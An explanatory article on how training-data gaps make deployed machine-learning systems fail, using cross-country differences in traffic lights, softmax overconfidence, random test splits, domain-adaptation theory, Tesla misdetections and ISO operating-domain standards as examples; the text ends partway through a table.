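# Training-data gaps: how missing variations make deployed systems fail, and how the gaps are found and fixed

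## What a training-data gap is, and how traffic lights differ between countries

A training-data gap is a variation that a machine-learning system encounters in use but that was absent, or nearly absent, from the examples it learned from. A driving system trained only on dry roads has a gap for rain. One trained on a single country's traffic lights may have a gap for another country's, where the lamps can differ in shade or order and the same lamp can have a different meaning. Software that recognises faces or household objects has similar gaps. Traffic lights are a convenient first example because governments have written rules for how signals must look and how drivers must respond to them.

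### Learning from labelled examples

Most modern systems that read traffic lights are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers film streets from a car, and people draw a box around each signal in the images and label it. During training, the network produces its own label for an image, and the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to bring that label closer to the one a person gave. After many steps, the network can label images it has never processed. It learns to connect coloured pixels with the label "go" from the examples, because nobody writes in the rule that green means go.

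*Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks*, a survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues (2023), divides the task into finding the lights in an image and classifying their colour and any arrow. The choice of labels matters as well as the choice of pictures. One American collection in the survey has seven labels: go, go forward, go left, warning, warning left, stop and stop left. None fits a signal that shows red and yellow together, which is a separate state in a German collection. A network trained on the American labels cannot output that state, however clear the image.

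Developers keep some labelled examples, called the test set, out of training and use them to measure how often the network makes mistakes. The training and test sets often come from the same recordings. The Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset, for instance, consists of images filmed along El Camino Real in California and split into training and test sets of nearly equal size, so a kind of signal absent from that road is absent from both.

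The distribution of a source of examples is the mix of inputs it produces and how often each kind occurs. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, explains the idea with road surfaces in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Suppose the training data form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. A damp road after the rain has stopped lies between the clusters, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both, and the data provide no basis for a response. Damp, frozen and flooded roads are all out-of-distribution inputs here, because the training source never or almost never produced inputs of those kinds.

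Other things are missing because they are rare. In Koopman's comparison, a record of a million Powerball lottery tickets would probably contain no $1 million prize, although such prizes exist. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile. Foreign traffic lights, by contrast, are common in their own countries, but a developer who films only at home could collect data for years without recording one.

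### What counts as an edge case

For vehicle safety, Koopman defines edge cases as things "under-represented (or entirely missing) in the training data", however common they are on the road. A high-visibility vest is an ordinary object, but it is an edge case for a car whose training routes avoided construction zones. Koopman's team found that an early perception system, whose training had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Companies often call failures of this sort "edge cases" in a way that suggests they are freakish and therefore excusable, and Koopman objects to that use.

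Sometimes every part of a scene is familiar and only the combination is new. A person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian waiting to cross, or a construction worker who will shortly flip the sign to "slow". The car should stop for the pedestrian, let them cross and drive on, but if the person is a worker, it has to wait until the sign turns.

Koopman goes further and argues that any mistake by an automated vehicle, absent an equipment defect, is by definition an encounter with an edge case. This definition is too broad to explain much, because if every error counts as evidence of missing data, no error can reveal a different fault, such as wrong labels on examples that were plentiful in the training set. We can reject the definition and still accept the narrower point that how common something is on the road is a poor guide to whether a particular system has learned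 it.

### Appearance gaps and rule gaps

In an appearance gap, something looks different but means the same, such as a bluer "go" light. In a rule gap, something familiar has a different meaning. For example, a red lamp that has always meant stop may have a green arrow lit beside it that allows a driver to turn. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) makes the same distinction in its standard *Colours of Light Signals*, which covers the shades of signal lamps and leaves their meanings to traffic conventions and regulations.

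If the training data lacks a traffic light's appearance, the network may miss the lamp or get its colour wrong. When the gap is in the rules instead, the network can identify every lamp correctly and the car can still do the wrong thing.

### Japan's "blue" lights

The best-known difference in appearance is Japan's go signal, which drivers call *ao* (blue). The *道路交通法施行令* (1960), the Cabinet (内閣) order that puts the Road Traffic Act into effect, also lists it as a "blue light". According to the Fukuoka police (福岡県警察) in *交通信号機*, Japan's first electric signal was an American import installed at the Hibiya crossing in Tokyo in 1930. According to Suzuki in *Grue-Type Errors on Traffic Light Colour-Name Responses*, the go signal was at first called *midori* (green) and became "blue" in 1947.

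In older Japanese, *ao* meant green as well as blue, and many green things still have *ao* in their names, such as *ao-ringo*, a green apple. It is less certain why Japanese speakers use *ao* rather than *midori* ("green") for a traffic light. Ogura (小倉, 2012) reviews the theories in *青信号はなぜ緑信号ではないのか*. One is that Japanese habitually pairs red with blue, even when the thing called "blue" is green. Another, from the linguistic work of Stanlaw, is that *ao* suggests freshness and beginning, much as English speakers call a new recruit green, and so suits a signal for cars to start moving. Some writers trace the usage to ancient Chinese cosmology, although Chinese speakers say "green light". Korean speakers do say "blue signal", but Ogura's only source for this is one teacher.

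The Japanese habit of calling the go lamp "blue" is a poor guide to the colour people see. Suzuki gave Japanese university students a drawing of a traffic light and asked them to fill in the colours. In 2020, 108 of 141 valid answers had "blue" for the go lamp and 33 had "green". Some students misread the task and coloured in the picture, and nearly all of them used green. The Japanese name therefore matters to a learned system only if it appears in the labels.

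The lamps are still somewhat blue, but the usual explanation for this is weakly supported. Hale (2025), in *Why Does Japan Have Blue Traffic Lights?*, repeats the popular account that the government set official standards in 1973 and chose the green closest to blue. The amendment notes to the Cabinet order's two articles on the meaning and order of signals list no change in that year. The choice could still be in a technical rule, because the order leaves the structure and performance of signals to lower-level regulations. The current colour limits come from the National Police Agency. In a *仕様書* (2026) for LED bulbs in pedestrian signals, the Hokkaido police (北海道警察) require the colour to follow the agency's specification No. 1014 but do not repeat its numerical limits.

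A bluish green also has a safety purpose, in Japan and well beyond it. To people with red-green colour deficiency, red, yellow and a pure green can all look alike. Ochiai (2016), in *Universal Design Signal for Color Deficient Drivers*, explains that standard-setters moved the permitted green towards blue so that these drivers could at least pick out the go signal. Measurements from Japan count against Ochiai's further claim that all countries build signals to the same specification. Ayama, Takahashi and colleagues (1982), in *Apparent Hue of the Light Signal of Road Traffic Control*, found the Japanese limits for "blue" considerably different from the international ones. Suzuki describes the Japanese range as partly inside the international range for green and entirely outside the one for blue. CIE's earlier *Colours of Light Signals* allowed countries to adopt narrower limits than its own,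 but the Japanese range differs by more than that.

Ayama and colleagues asked three observers to name the colours of lights within the Japanese limits, and most of the lights looked greenish-blue or bluish-green. Signals on city roads ranged from pure blue to yellowish-green. Nakashima (1988), in *Characteristics of color vision and apparent hue of the road traffic light*, used five observers and found that many signals fell outside both the Japanese and the international recommendations. The signals also looked bluer to dark-adapted eyes, although the lamps themselves had not changed. Both studies are small and old. UTMS's *Traffic signal lights* (2021), from a Japanese traffic-systems society, describes LEDs replacing incandescent bulbs nationwide.

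"Green" lamps outside Japan are also somewhat blue. Electronic Design's *Bluish-Green LEDs Are Traffic Signals*, a trade notice, describes a 505-nanometre lamp, on the blue side of green, designed to meet American and many other standards for green signals. Stanlaw, whom Ogura cites, sees hardly any difference between signal colours in Japan, Europe and America. A new lamp in Tokyo therefore probably differs only slightly from one in Chicago, and by less than the spread Ayama and colleagues found within Japan. The lamps most likely to fall outside a foreign training set are the icy turquoise ones that Hale associates with older installations.

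### The order of the lamps

The arrangement of the lights differs more sharply between countries than their shade. Japanese signals may be vertical, with red at the top, or horizontal, with red on the right under the Cabinet order. Taiwan's horizontal signals have red on the left, according to a rule published by Taipei's city government (臺北市政府), which puts green arrows in the same row. FHWA's *Figure 4D-3. Typical Arrangements of Signal Lenses in Signal Faces*, from the 2003 edition of the American manual on traffic control devices, also shows red on the left of a horizontal signal.

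One of Suzuki's students suggested that Japan puts red nearest the middle of the road so that roadside trees will not hide it. That would explain why the order is reversed in Taiwan and the United States, since people there drive on the right and people in Japan drive on the left.

The order of the lamps matters because position is a useful clue to colour. Ochiai reports that in daylight, colour-deficient drivers rely on the position of the lit lamp, although this takes them about 0.5 seconds, compared with 0.2 for other drivers. A network may also learn to rely on position. If it was trained on horizontal signals with red on the left, that clue will be misleading in Japan, where horizontal signals have green on the left.

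Housings also vary within a single country, though in smaller ways. According to UTMS, lenses in Japan may be 20 to 45 centimetres in diameter, and 25 is the most common size. Older signals needed hoods to keep sunlight off the bulbs, but many newer LED signals have none.

### Arrows, red with amber, and flashing lamps

The green arrow is the standard example of a rule gap. Under the Cabinet order, a vehicle in Japan may move in the direction of the arrow even when the main signal is red or yellow. Hokkaido Government's *Major road signs and traffic lights in Japan*, a short guide in English, includes the rule among its few tips on signals. The combination also occurs elsewhere, such as at some American left-turn signals, so whether it is a gap depends on the system's training data. A system whose training examples of red lights never included a green arrow would likely stop and block a lane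 of traffic that has the right to turn.

Yellow arrows are the more dangerous case. American signals include yellow left-turn arrows for cars. The Japan Automobile Federation's *Traffic Rules in Japan*, a guide for foreign drivers, explains that a yellow arrow there permits only streetcars to proceed, and other vehicles must wait. A system trained on American signals could recognise the arrow's shape and colour perfectly and still act on a signal meant only for streetcars.

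In Germany, red and amber light up together just before green, which is why the German collection needs its extra label. Modern Japanese signals go from blue to yellow to red without this phase, although the Fukuoka police note that the 1930 signal at Hibiya lit its yellow lamp along with the others when it changed. A system trained without examples of the combination would probably report either red or yellow. The likely effect is minor, since the car would only start a moment late.

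Flashing lamps are harder because a single photograph of a flashing red signal looks like either steady red or a signal that is switched off, depending on the instant. In Japan a driver at a flashing red must stop and may then go on, so a car that took it for steady red could wait indefinitely. A driver at a flashing yellow may proceed with care. Hokkaido has single-lamp signals in its suburbs that only flash, and Ochiai notes that many ordinary three-lamp signals switch to flashing late at night, so the rule at one junction can depend on the hour. Taiwan also has a flashing green. According to a school safety sheet there, *道路交通號誌*, it means that the green period is ending and that drivers who have not yet entered the junction should try not to. The Japanese order has no flashing "blue" signal for cars.

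The bluer lamp is an illustrative example, not a case from a crash report. The documented failures are similar, such as the trouble with yellow clothing that Koopman's team found. The nearest crash in the literature on signal colour involved a human driver in their own country. Ochiai recounts that early one morning in June 2014, a colour-deficient driver in Sendai mistook a flashing red signal for a flashing yellow one, drove on without stopping and hit a taxi, killing two people in it. Making green lights bluer does not make red and yellow easier to tell apart.

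## Why the system fails and its own tests do not show it

A classifier that sorts lamps by hue alone is enough to show how a bluish "go" light can cause an error. Hue is a colour's position on a circle of 360 degrees, with red at 0, yellow at 60, green at 120 and blue at 240. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer films the streets of one country and labels the lamps by colour. The red lamps have hues from 350 to 10 degrees, the yellow lamps from 40 to 55 and the green lamps from 140 to 170. The developer also labels some objects that are not signals as "background". The only bluish objects in that group are shop signs, with hues from 200 to 240 degrees.

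### Boundaries where there are no examples

The training software has to set a hue boundary between "green" and "background". Any boundary between 170 and 200 degrees labels every training example correctly, so the examples don't determine where in that range it should go. If the software puts it halfway, at 185, the classifier will label a foreign "go" lamp at 180 degrees as green. It will label a slightly bluer lamp, at 190, as background, and the car will proceed as if there were no signal there.

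If the developer had filmed no shop signs, the nearest examples beyond green would be the red lamps at 350 degrees. The halfway boundary would move to 260 degrees, and the classifier would label both foreign lamps green. So the shop signs determine whether it labels the bluer lamp correctly. A test set from the same streets cannot reveal the problem, because it has no lamps between 170 and 200 degrees either. Classifiers with boundaries at 172 and 198 degrees would both get a perfect score.

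Some researchers sort signals this way. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, labels traffic lights by checking their bright pixels against fixed ranges of hue. Green runs from 100 to 190 degrees on a 360-degree scale. These labels matched human labels for 97.81% of 11,318 lights. Loosening the limits for yellow caught many more yellow lights but also mislabelled many red ones as yellow, so the boundaries are a compromise even for familiar lamps. *Audio-Visual Traffic Light State Detection for Urban Robots* (2024) reports green hues from 150 to 200 degrees for pedestrian signals. It suggests that these differ slightly from the hues of vehicle signals partly because design and manufacture vary by region. A pedestrian lamp at 195 degrees would fall outside the green range in *AnchorReasoning*. The comparison is rough because cameras also affect hue. Bosch (2017), for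 example, warns that colours in some converted images in its traffic-light dataset may look unusual.

A neural network uses far more than hue, but its training data limit it in the same way. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) shows this with small networks trained to reproduce the curve y = x² for x from −3 to 3. The networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged, so each network builds the curve out of straight segments. Adding training points between −3 and 3 cut the error almost tenfold, mainly by placing the joints between segments better. Beyond 3 there are no training points to create another joint, so the last segment continues in a straight line. If its slope is 6, the output at x = 10 will be about 51, while the correct value is 100. Similarly, more film of the home streets would improve the labels there but do little for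 the labels under a bluer lamp.

The network will still output a label for that lamp, but the label may be close to a guess. *Zeus* (2020) describes such a failure in a self-driving car that a University of Toronto team built for a student competition. The team trained the car's detector on more than 17,000 images with two signal states, red and green. The competition then included flashing red signals, which are unlit half the time, and the detector's labels for unlit signals were "close to random". The team had planned to recognise flashing by counting the red and off detections among the last 20. They wrote a separate program to find unlit lamps, but it worked poorly in changing light. They eventually treated flashing red as steady red with a five-second limit, and concluded that they should have included "off" as a state in training.

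### Missing a "go" light and missing a "stop" light

The harm from an undetected signal depends on what the car does when it detects none. Zeus carried a map of where the traffic lights were. It treated each one as red by default and proceeded only when it had detected every relevant light as green. With that policy, missing a "stop" light does no harm, since the car stops anyway, and missing a "go" light causes a delay. A car without such a map has no other information that a light is there, so it drives on when it detects none. That is correct if the missed light was "go", but if it was "stop", the car may drive into crossing traffic.

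*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests the same red default for vehicles that know where to expect signals. Most errors in the detection results it discusses were missed lights, which were far more common at a distance, when the car still has time to detect the light. It also proposes a separate safety claim for how often the system mistakes red for green. The red default does not protect against that mistake, because the detector reports green and the car goes.

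The default also causes a problem in a country where the "go" lamps are too blue for the detector. The car would stop at every green light and stay there, with other drivers coming up behind it. Zeus had a 60-second timer to prevent endless waiting, and its engineers credit the timer with keeping the car from getting stuck during one of the competition's challenges. On a public road, a timer like that could release the car while the signal was red.

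### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that produces correct labels in training but relies on a clue that can fail elsewhere. In a training set of vertical traffic signals, "a red lamp means stop" and "the top lamp means stop" give the same label to every image. Training reduces error, and both rules have the same error, so the labels do not favour colour over position.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a network that is trained to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, then receives a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow. No training photo had a yellow pixel there. One rule the network could learn ignores the pixel, and another swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever the pixel is yellow. Both rules fit the training data equally well, and a network can represent one nearly as easily as the other. Which one it learns depends on the kinds of rule the learning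 algorithm favours.

Few engineers would worry about the yellow pixel, because a rule that swaps the labels looks needlessly complicated. The top-lamp rule is more plausible, because the height of the bright spot within the housing is often easier to detect than its colour. The median traffic light in Bosch's training images is about 8.6 pixels wide, so only a handful of pixels show a lamp's colour, and glare can wash it out.

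In a horizontal signal, all three lamps are at the height of the yellow lamp in a vertical one. A network that relied on height alone would probably report yellow whichever lamp was lit. A network that had learned to rely on left and right from American horizontal signals would report "go" for a red light in Japan, where the order is reversed. Most networks probably combine colour and position, and would make such errors only some of the time. Testers can measure how far a network depends on position by rotating the signals in its test images.

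More images of vertical signals would not remove the top-lamp shortcut, no matter how many shades of red and green they contained. The training set needs images in which the lamp's position and color conflict, because only those images make the shortcut produce errors that training can correct.

### High confidence far from the data

It would help if the network's confidence dropped whenever a lamp was unfamiliar, since the car could then slow down or request help. Confidence here is a number that the network calculates. It computes a score for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

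confidence in a label = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

Confidence depends only on the differences between scores. With two labels, confidence is 73% when the higher score leads by 1 and 99.3% when it leads by 5.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a ReLU network approaches 100% as the input moves away from the data in almost any direction. This happens because the network's scores are made of straight segments. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where every score changes along a straight line. Unless the slopes are identical, one score becomes larger than the others, and its lead grows with distance. For example, if two scores start level and one gains 0.5 for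 each unit of distance, the confidence is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only delays the rise.

The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. So Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real images. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 95% on new photos of the same kinds and still 80% on photos of house numbers, for which none of its ten labels was correct. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the new animal and vehicle photos would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. Another network, trained on handwritten digits, averaged 99% confidence on digits and 82% on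 handwritten letters.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) later tested networks on eight datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* and found that outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. The constant is close to the best answer a network could give if it had to ignore the input, which for a classifier is the mix of labels in its training set. They traced the drift to the network's later layers. An unfamiliar image produces weaker signals there, so the fixed numbers that each layer adds have more influence on the output. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

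These findings are compatible with the theorem, which concerns inputs far beyond the range of any real image. Hein and colleagues also found that confidence was lower on unfamiliar photos than on familiar ones, but often still too high to be a useful warning.

The constant is not always a safe answer either. In *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) report that 48% of the labelled lights in Bosch's training set are green, more than in any other category. For an unfamiliar lamp, a classifier trained on those lights would tend to drift towards a 48% probability of green, so "green" would still be its top label. Kang and colleagues suggest letting the network abstain, and training it to predict rewards of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With Bosch's mix of labels, always answering "green" would earn about −1.6 on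 average, so abstaining becomes the best constant answer.

Other researchers have changed the network itself. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra label whose probability dominates for inputs far from the training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks, a single layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, keeps the output within limits however far the input is from the training data. It reports the same behaviour in ordinary networks on small problems, although an output within those limits can still be wrong.

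A bluish lamp is also much closer to the training data than the inputs in these proofs. Hein and colleagues tried to lower confidence by training on images of random noise as well as photos. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten labels. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photos of other things, hardly changed, from 76.4% to 76.1%. A foreign traffic light looks far more like a familiar one than like noise, so the CIFAR-100 result is the better guide to what would happen on the road.

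### Why a random split hides the gap

Developers often make a test set by shuffling all their labelled images and setting some aside, perhaps a fifth. This random split gives a fair estimate of the error on new images from the same source. But apart from chance differences, the test set has the same mix of images as the training set, so it also has the same gaps.

A short formula gives the size of the resulting mistake. Let q be the share of inputs in use that belong to kinds the training set lacked:

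deployed error = (1 − q) × error on seen kinds + q × error on unseen kinds

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the error is 1% on seen kinds and 60% on unseen ones. The randomly split test set contains no unseen kinds (q = 0), so the measured error is 1%. In a country where 30% of inputs are of unseen kinds (q = 0.3), the error is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 60% = 18.7%. A test set a hundred times larger, split the same way, would measure the 1% more precisely but would not reveal the 18.7%.

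Relying on the test score can also lead the developer to work on the wrong problem. Halving the error on seen kinds would halve the test error but cut the deployed error only to 18.35%. If the developer instead halved the error on unseen kinds, the deployed error would fall to 9.7%, and the test score would not change. A national average also hides how unevenly the errors fall. On a commute where every signal is of an unseen kind, q is 1 and the error is 60% every day.

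In driving data, frames from the same place can also be almost identical. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined two datasets used for systems that map the road around a car from its sensors. More than 80% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, and more than 40% in Argoverse 2, came from within five metres of a training sample. A system could therefore score well by recognising a place and recalling its map. When the researchers separated the training and test locations, some methods lost more than 0.45 in mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds and labels objects. Some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best also changed.

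Bosch avoided this kind of overlap in its traffic-light dataset by recording the test set separately from the training set, "but within the same region". According to Huang and colleagues, the training images come from the San Francisco Bay Area and the test images from a video shot in Palo Alto. The scenes differ somewhat, averaging 2.11 lights per image in training and 1.62 in the test. A good test score is therefore some evidence that a network can read signals on streets it was not trained on.

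But Palo Alto is in the Bay Area, and its signals follow the same Californian practice, so the test cannot measure errors on Japanese signals. Its 8,334 images are also consecutive frames at about 15 per second, which amounts to only a little over nine minutes of video. The training set has 13 categories, including arrows, but the test labels are only red, yellow, green and off, so the score does not measure whether a network can tell which way an arrow points. Bosch does not claim broad coverage and states that the dataset is not for production use.

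### What theory can guarantee in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a classifier trained in one place and used in another. With high probability,

error in the new place ≤ error in the old place + D + sampling allowance + λ

D measures how much the inputs differ between the two places. Any two classifiers of the type in use have a rate of disagreement in each place, and D is the largest difference between those two rates across all such pairs. In the hue example, classifiers with boundaries at 172 and 198 degrees never disagree at home, because nothing there has a hue between those values. If 30% of the inputs abroad have a hue in that range, the two classifiers disagree on those inputs, so D is at least 30 percentage points. Researchers can estimate D without labels, because it depends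 only on whether classifiers agree, not on which one is right.

The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type could achieve in the two places. Rule gaps make it larger. For a car, a yellow arrow is a warning in the United States and an order to wait in Japan. If the images are identical and such arrows make up 5% of the signals in each country, a classifier that uses only the image must be wrong about them in one country, so λ is at least 5 percentage points. If λ is large, no classifier of that type works well in both places, and low error at home does not guarantee low error in the new place.

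The sum is an upper bound, and the actual error may be much lower. For large networks, the bound is too high to be a useful estimate and is more useful as a list of what has to go right. The sampling allowance covers the uncertainty from measuring D on a limited number of images and grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a type of classifier can produce. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a million images from each place and 95% certainty, the allowance alone is about 68 percentage points. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* notes that the VC dimension of modern networks is typically far too large for the standard theorems to explain how well these networks work even on familiar data.

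A classifier that is perfect in the old place can fail in the new one even when every image keeps its meaning, as it does in an appearance gap. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, using inputs that alternate along a line. For example, suppose that of 200 evenly spaced points, the odd-numbered ones come from the old place and are all labelled "no", and the even-numbered ones come from the new place and are all labelled "yes". No point has changed its label, and the two sets cover almost exactly the same range. Yet any classifier that labels points "yes" on only one side of a single cut-off and is perfect in the old place will be wrong about at least 99 of the 100 points in the new one.

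Real signals do not alternate like this, since lamps of nearly the same colour usually have the same meaning. The theorems show that a guarantee requires some such link between the two places. Without labelled examples from the new place, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to succeed unless the inputs in the two places are similar and one classifier can do well in both. An appearance gap can make the inputs too different, and a rule gap can mean that no classifier is right in both places.

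### Three Tesla incidents

Drivers have filmed Tesla's driver-assistance software mistaking other objects for traffic lights. In an October 2020 case, listed as *Incident 97* in the AI Incident Database, a stationary car at a petrol station mistook two flags with "COOP" written vertically on them for traffic lights. Its display switched between red and yellow lights as the flags moved in the wind. The Drive attributed the error to the rounded red and orange letters.

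In June 2021, a Tesla behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights displayed them as a stream of lights flying towards the car at more than 80 miles per hour. The driver explained the cause in a second video, according to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*. The following month, a driver reported that a Tesla mistook the moon for a yellow light and kept slowing down. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 145* records the report and notes that stopping wrongly could cause accidents. SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* noted that the moon was unusually yellow that night, but that the speed on the display did not appear to change.

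Tesla has not published a cause for any of the three, and the available explanations are inferences from the videos. *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021), a blog post about the truck, attributes the error to training data that do not reflect that trucks can carry traffic lights. That is plausible, but the software correctly detected traffic lights ahead. The fault may instead be in ordinary code that treats traffic lights as fixed in place, and so places a new one on the road each time the camera detects the ones on the truck. Both faults would look the same on the display.

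The moon and the flags fit the hue example better. A detector trained on too few round yellow or red objects labeled "background" could mistake them for lamps. But Tesla may also have set the detector to accept some false alarms so that it would miss fewer red lights, in which case more training images might not have prevented these errors. The Zeus team's account of unlit signals is stronger evidence of a training-data gap, because the engineers published which signal states they had trained the detector on.

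## Listing the variations and estimating what the list misses

The Zeus engineers learned from a competition that their training labels had no state for an unlit lamp. A developer can look for omissions like this before filming anything. The developer states the operating domain, lists the attributes that vary within it, sets the possible values of each, counts the examples for each combination of values, and records which combinations have none.

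The operating domain, which engineers call the operational design domain, is the stated set of places, conditions and situations in which a system is meant to work. "Public roads in Japan" is too vague to check data against. "Streets in Tokyo and Osaka, day and night, at junctions with any signal the Cabinet order permits" is better, partly because someone can look up the permitted signals in the order.

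Continuous attributes, such as colour, need carefully chosen values. If "green" covers every hue from 140 to 190 degrees, a dataset with nothing above 170 will still have thousands of examples under "green", and the count won't show that bluish lamps are missing. Narrower bands would reveal the gap, but they also multiply the combinations that need examples.

A combination may have no examples because it can't occur, because it lies outside the operating domain, or because nobody has filmed it yet. The record should give the reason, since only the last is a training-data gap.

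### What the standards require

*Road Vehicles* (2023), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard better known as ISO 34503, sets out how to describe an operating domain. Its earlier draft, *Road Vehicles* (2022), sorts the domain's attributes under three headings. Scenery covers fixed things such as lanes, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions include weather, light and data connections, and dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. A developer can include an attribute, exclude it or allow it on a condition. The draft's table of contents has no heading for traffic signals alone, and the nearest is "drivable area signs". A developer working through the headings therefore still has to think of lamp shade and lamp order unaided.

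The draft also distinguishes the operating domain from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where the vehicle will be deployed. It states that in practice no definition will cover everything in the target domain, so the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. The draft also states that, before deployment, developers should compare their definition with the requirements of stakeholders, who may include local authorities. This could be the most useful step in the document for a foreign developer, because a Japanese city official is likely to know that a yellow arrow is for streetcars.

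ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as training-data gaps. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers are supposed to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. Listing variations moves scenarios from unknown to known, so developers can test them.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), sets data requirements for AI in series-production road vehicles. Developers must analyse their datasets for shortcomings that could violate a safety requirement, and specify how to prevent or reduce each one. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applies this analysis to every stage of a dataset's life, from collection and annotation to maintenance.

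Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the specification for a British vehicle that detects road signs. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs across a table of six features:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
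| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscured part of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

One of the data requirements is to have samples for "each viable combination" of these features. Six short rows of the table already give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The example dataset has 43 classes of sign, so covering every combination for every class would take at least 1,728 × 43 = 74,304 images, and the dataset has only about 52,000. Some combinations aren't viable, but the requirement would still be hard to meet with camera images alone. Hawkins reports too few samples with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

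The example also contains a country gap, because the images come from Germany but the vehicle is for British roads. One requirement is that every sign in the images also be found in the UK. The developers meet it by removing images of signs that are not used there, but this does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. Another requirement, equal numbers of samples for every sign in the British regulations, would expose the missing signs if someone counted against the regulations. The check that Hawkins describes instead starts from the classes already in the data, so it cannot reveal a sign that nobody collected. It merges some scarce wildlife warnings into a single class and discards surplus speed-limit signs. The document illustrates a process and no real car depends on it, but the same mistake would be easy to make with traffic lights.

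### Which countries the public datasets cover

Counting by country is a quick first check. The survey by Pavlitska and colleagues lists the public traffic-light datasets available in 2023, which come from four countries. The totals below count the two versions of one German dataset once, because they contain the same number of images.

| Country | Datasets | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 59,890 | 49% |
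| Germany | 2 | 45,979 | 37% |
| France | 1 | 11,179 | 9% |
| China | 1 | 5,786 | 5% |

The images are less varied than their number suggests. All the French images come from a single drive of about nine minutes through Paris. The largest American dataset, LISA, covers San Francisco, Berkeley and Chicago, and the largest German one, DriveU, covers eleven cities.

Researchers have also filmed signals in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Egypt and Brazil, according to the survey's list of recognition methods, but those images are private. A developer without a recording programme in Japan therefore could not have filled a gap in its Japanese data from the datasets in the survey's main table. Large companies have private collections too, so the table does not show what their cars have learned from.

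Such a gap can be slow to close, as in India. Gautam and Kumar (2022) report in *An Indian Roads Dataset for Supported and Suspended Traffic Lights Detection* that none of the earlier Indian datasets was public. They mounted a phone in a car, drove a route of about 10 kilometres in each of two cities, and released 3,050 images. Their comparison of datasets also includes a much larger one from Tokyo, which covers streets but labels cars, people and traffic signs rather than traffic lights.

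The Indian data also show why the count has to include combinations. All the signals filmed in Chandigarh stand on supports, and all those filmed in New Delhi hang from above. Counting single values would reveal no gap, because both cities and both mountings are present, but two of the four combinations are missing. A network could therefore learn a shortcut that links the mounting to some other difference between the cities, such as the background or the type of lamp.

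Developers can easily count only the variations that a dataset's labels record. Many driving datasets record only whether a light is red, yellow or green. DriveU also records whether each signal is horizontal or vertical, how many lamps it has and which arrow or symbol it displays, so its second version has 620 distinct labels. With these labels, a developer can count the horizontal signals with a left arrow in seconds instead of having someone go through the images.

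### A worked example with five attributes

Suppose a developer lists five attributes of traffic lights:

- four shades of "go" lamp: yellowish green, pure green, bluish green and turquoise
- three arrangements: vertical, horizontal with red on the left, and horizontal with red on the right
- three arrow types: none, green and yellow
- four lighting conditions: daylight, low sun, dusk and night
- two lamp technologies: LED and incandescent bulb

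There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 288 full combinations. Collecting examples of all of them may be impractical, so a developer can begin with pairs of values, such as "turquoise at night" or "horizontal with red on the right, and a yellow arrow". The number of pairs for any two attributes is the number of values of one multiplied by the number of values of the other.

Now suppose all the data come from a country where every signal is vertical and every "go" lamp is pure green. The last column gives the maximum number of pairs such data could contain, however long the developer keeps filming.

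| Attributes | Possible pairs | Most that one shade and one arrangement can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Shade and arrangement | 12 | 1 |
| Shade and arrow | 12 | 3 |
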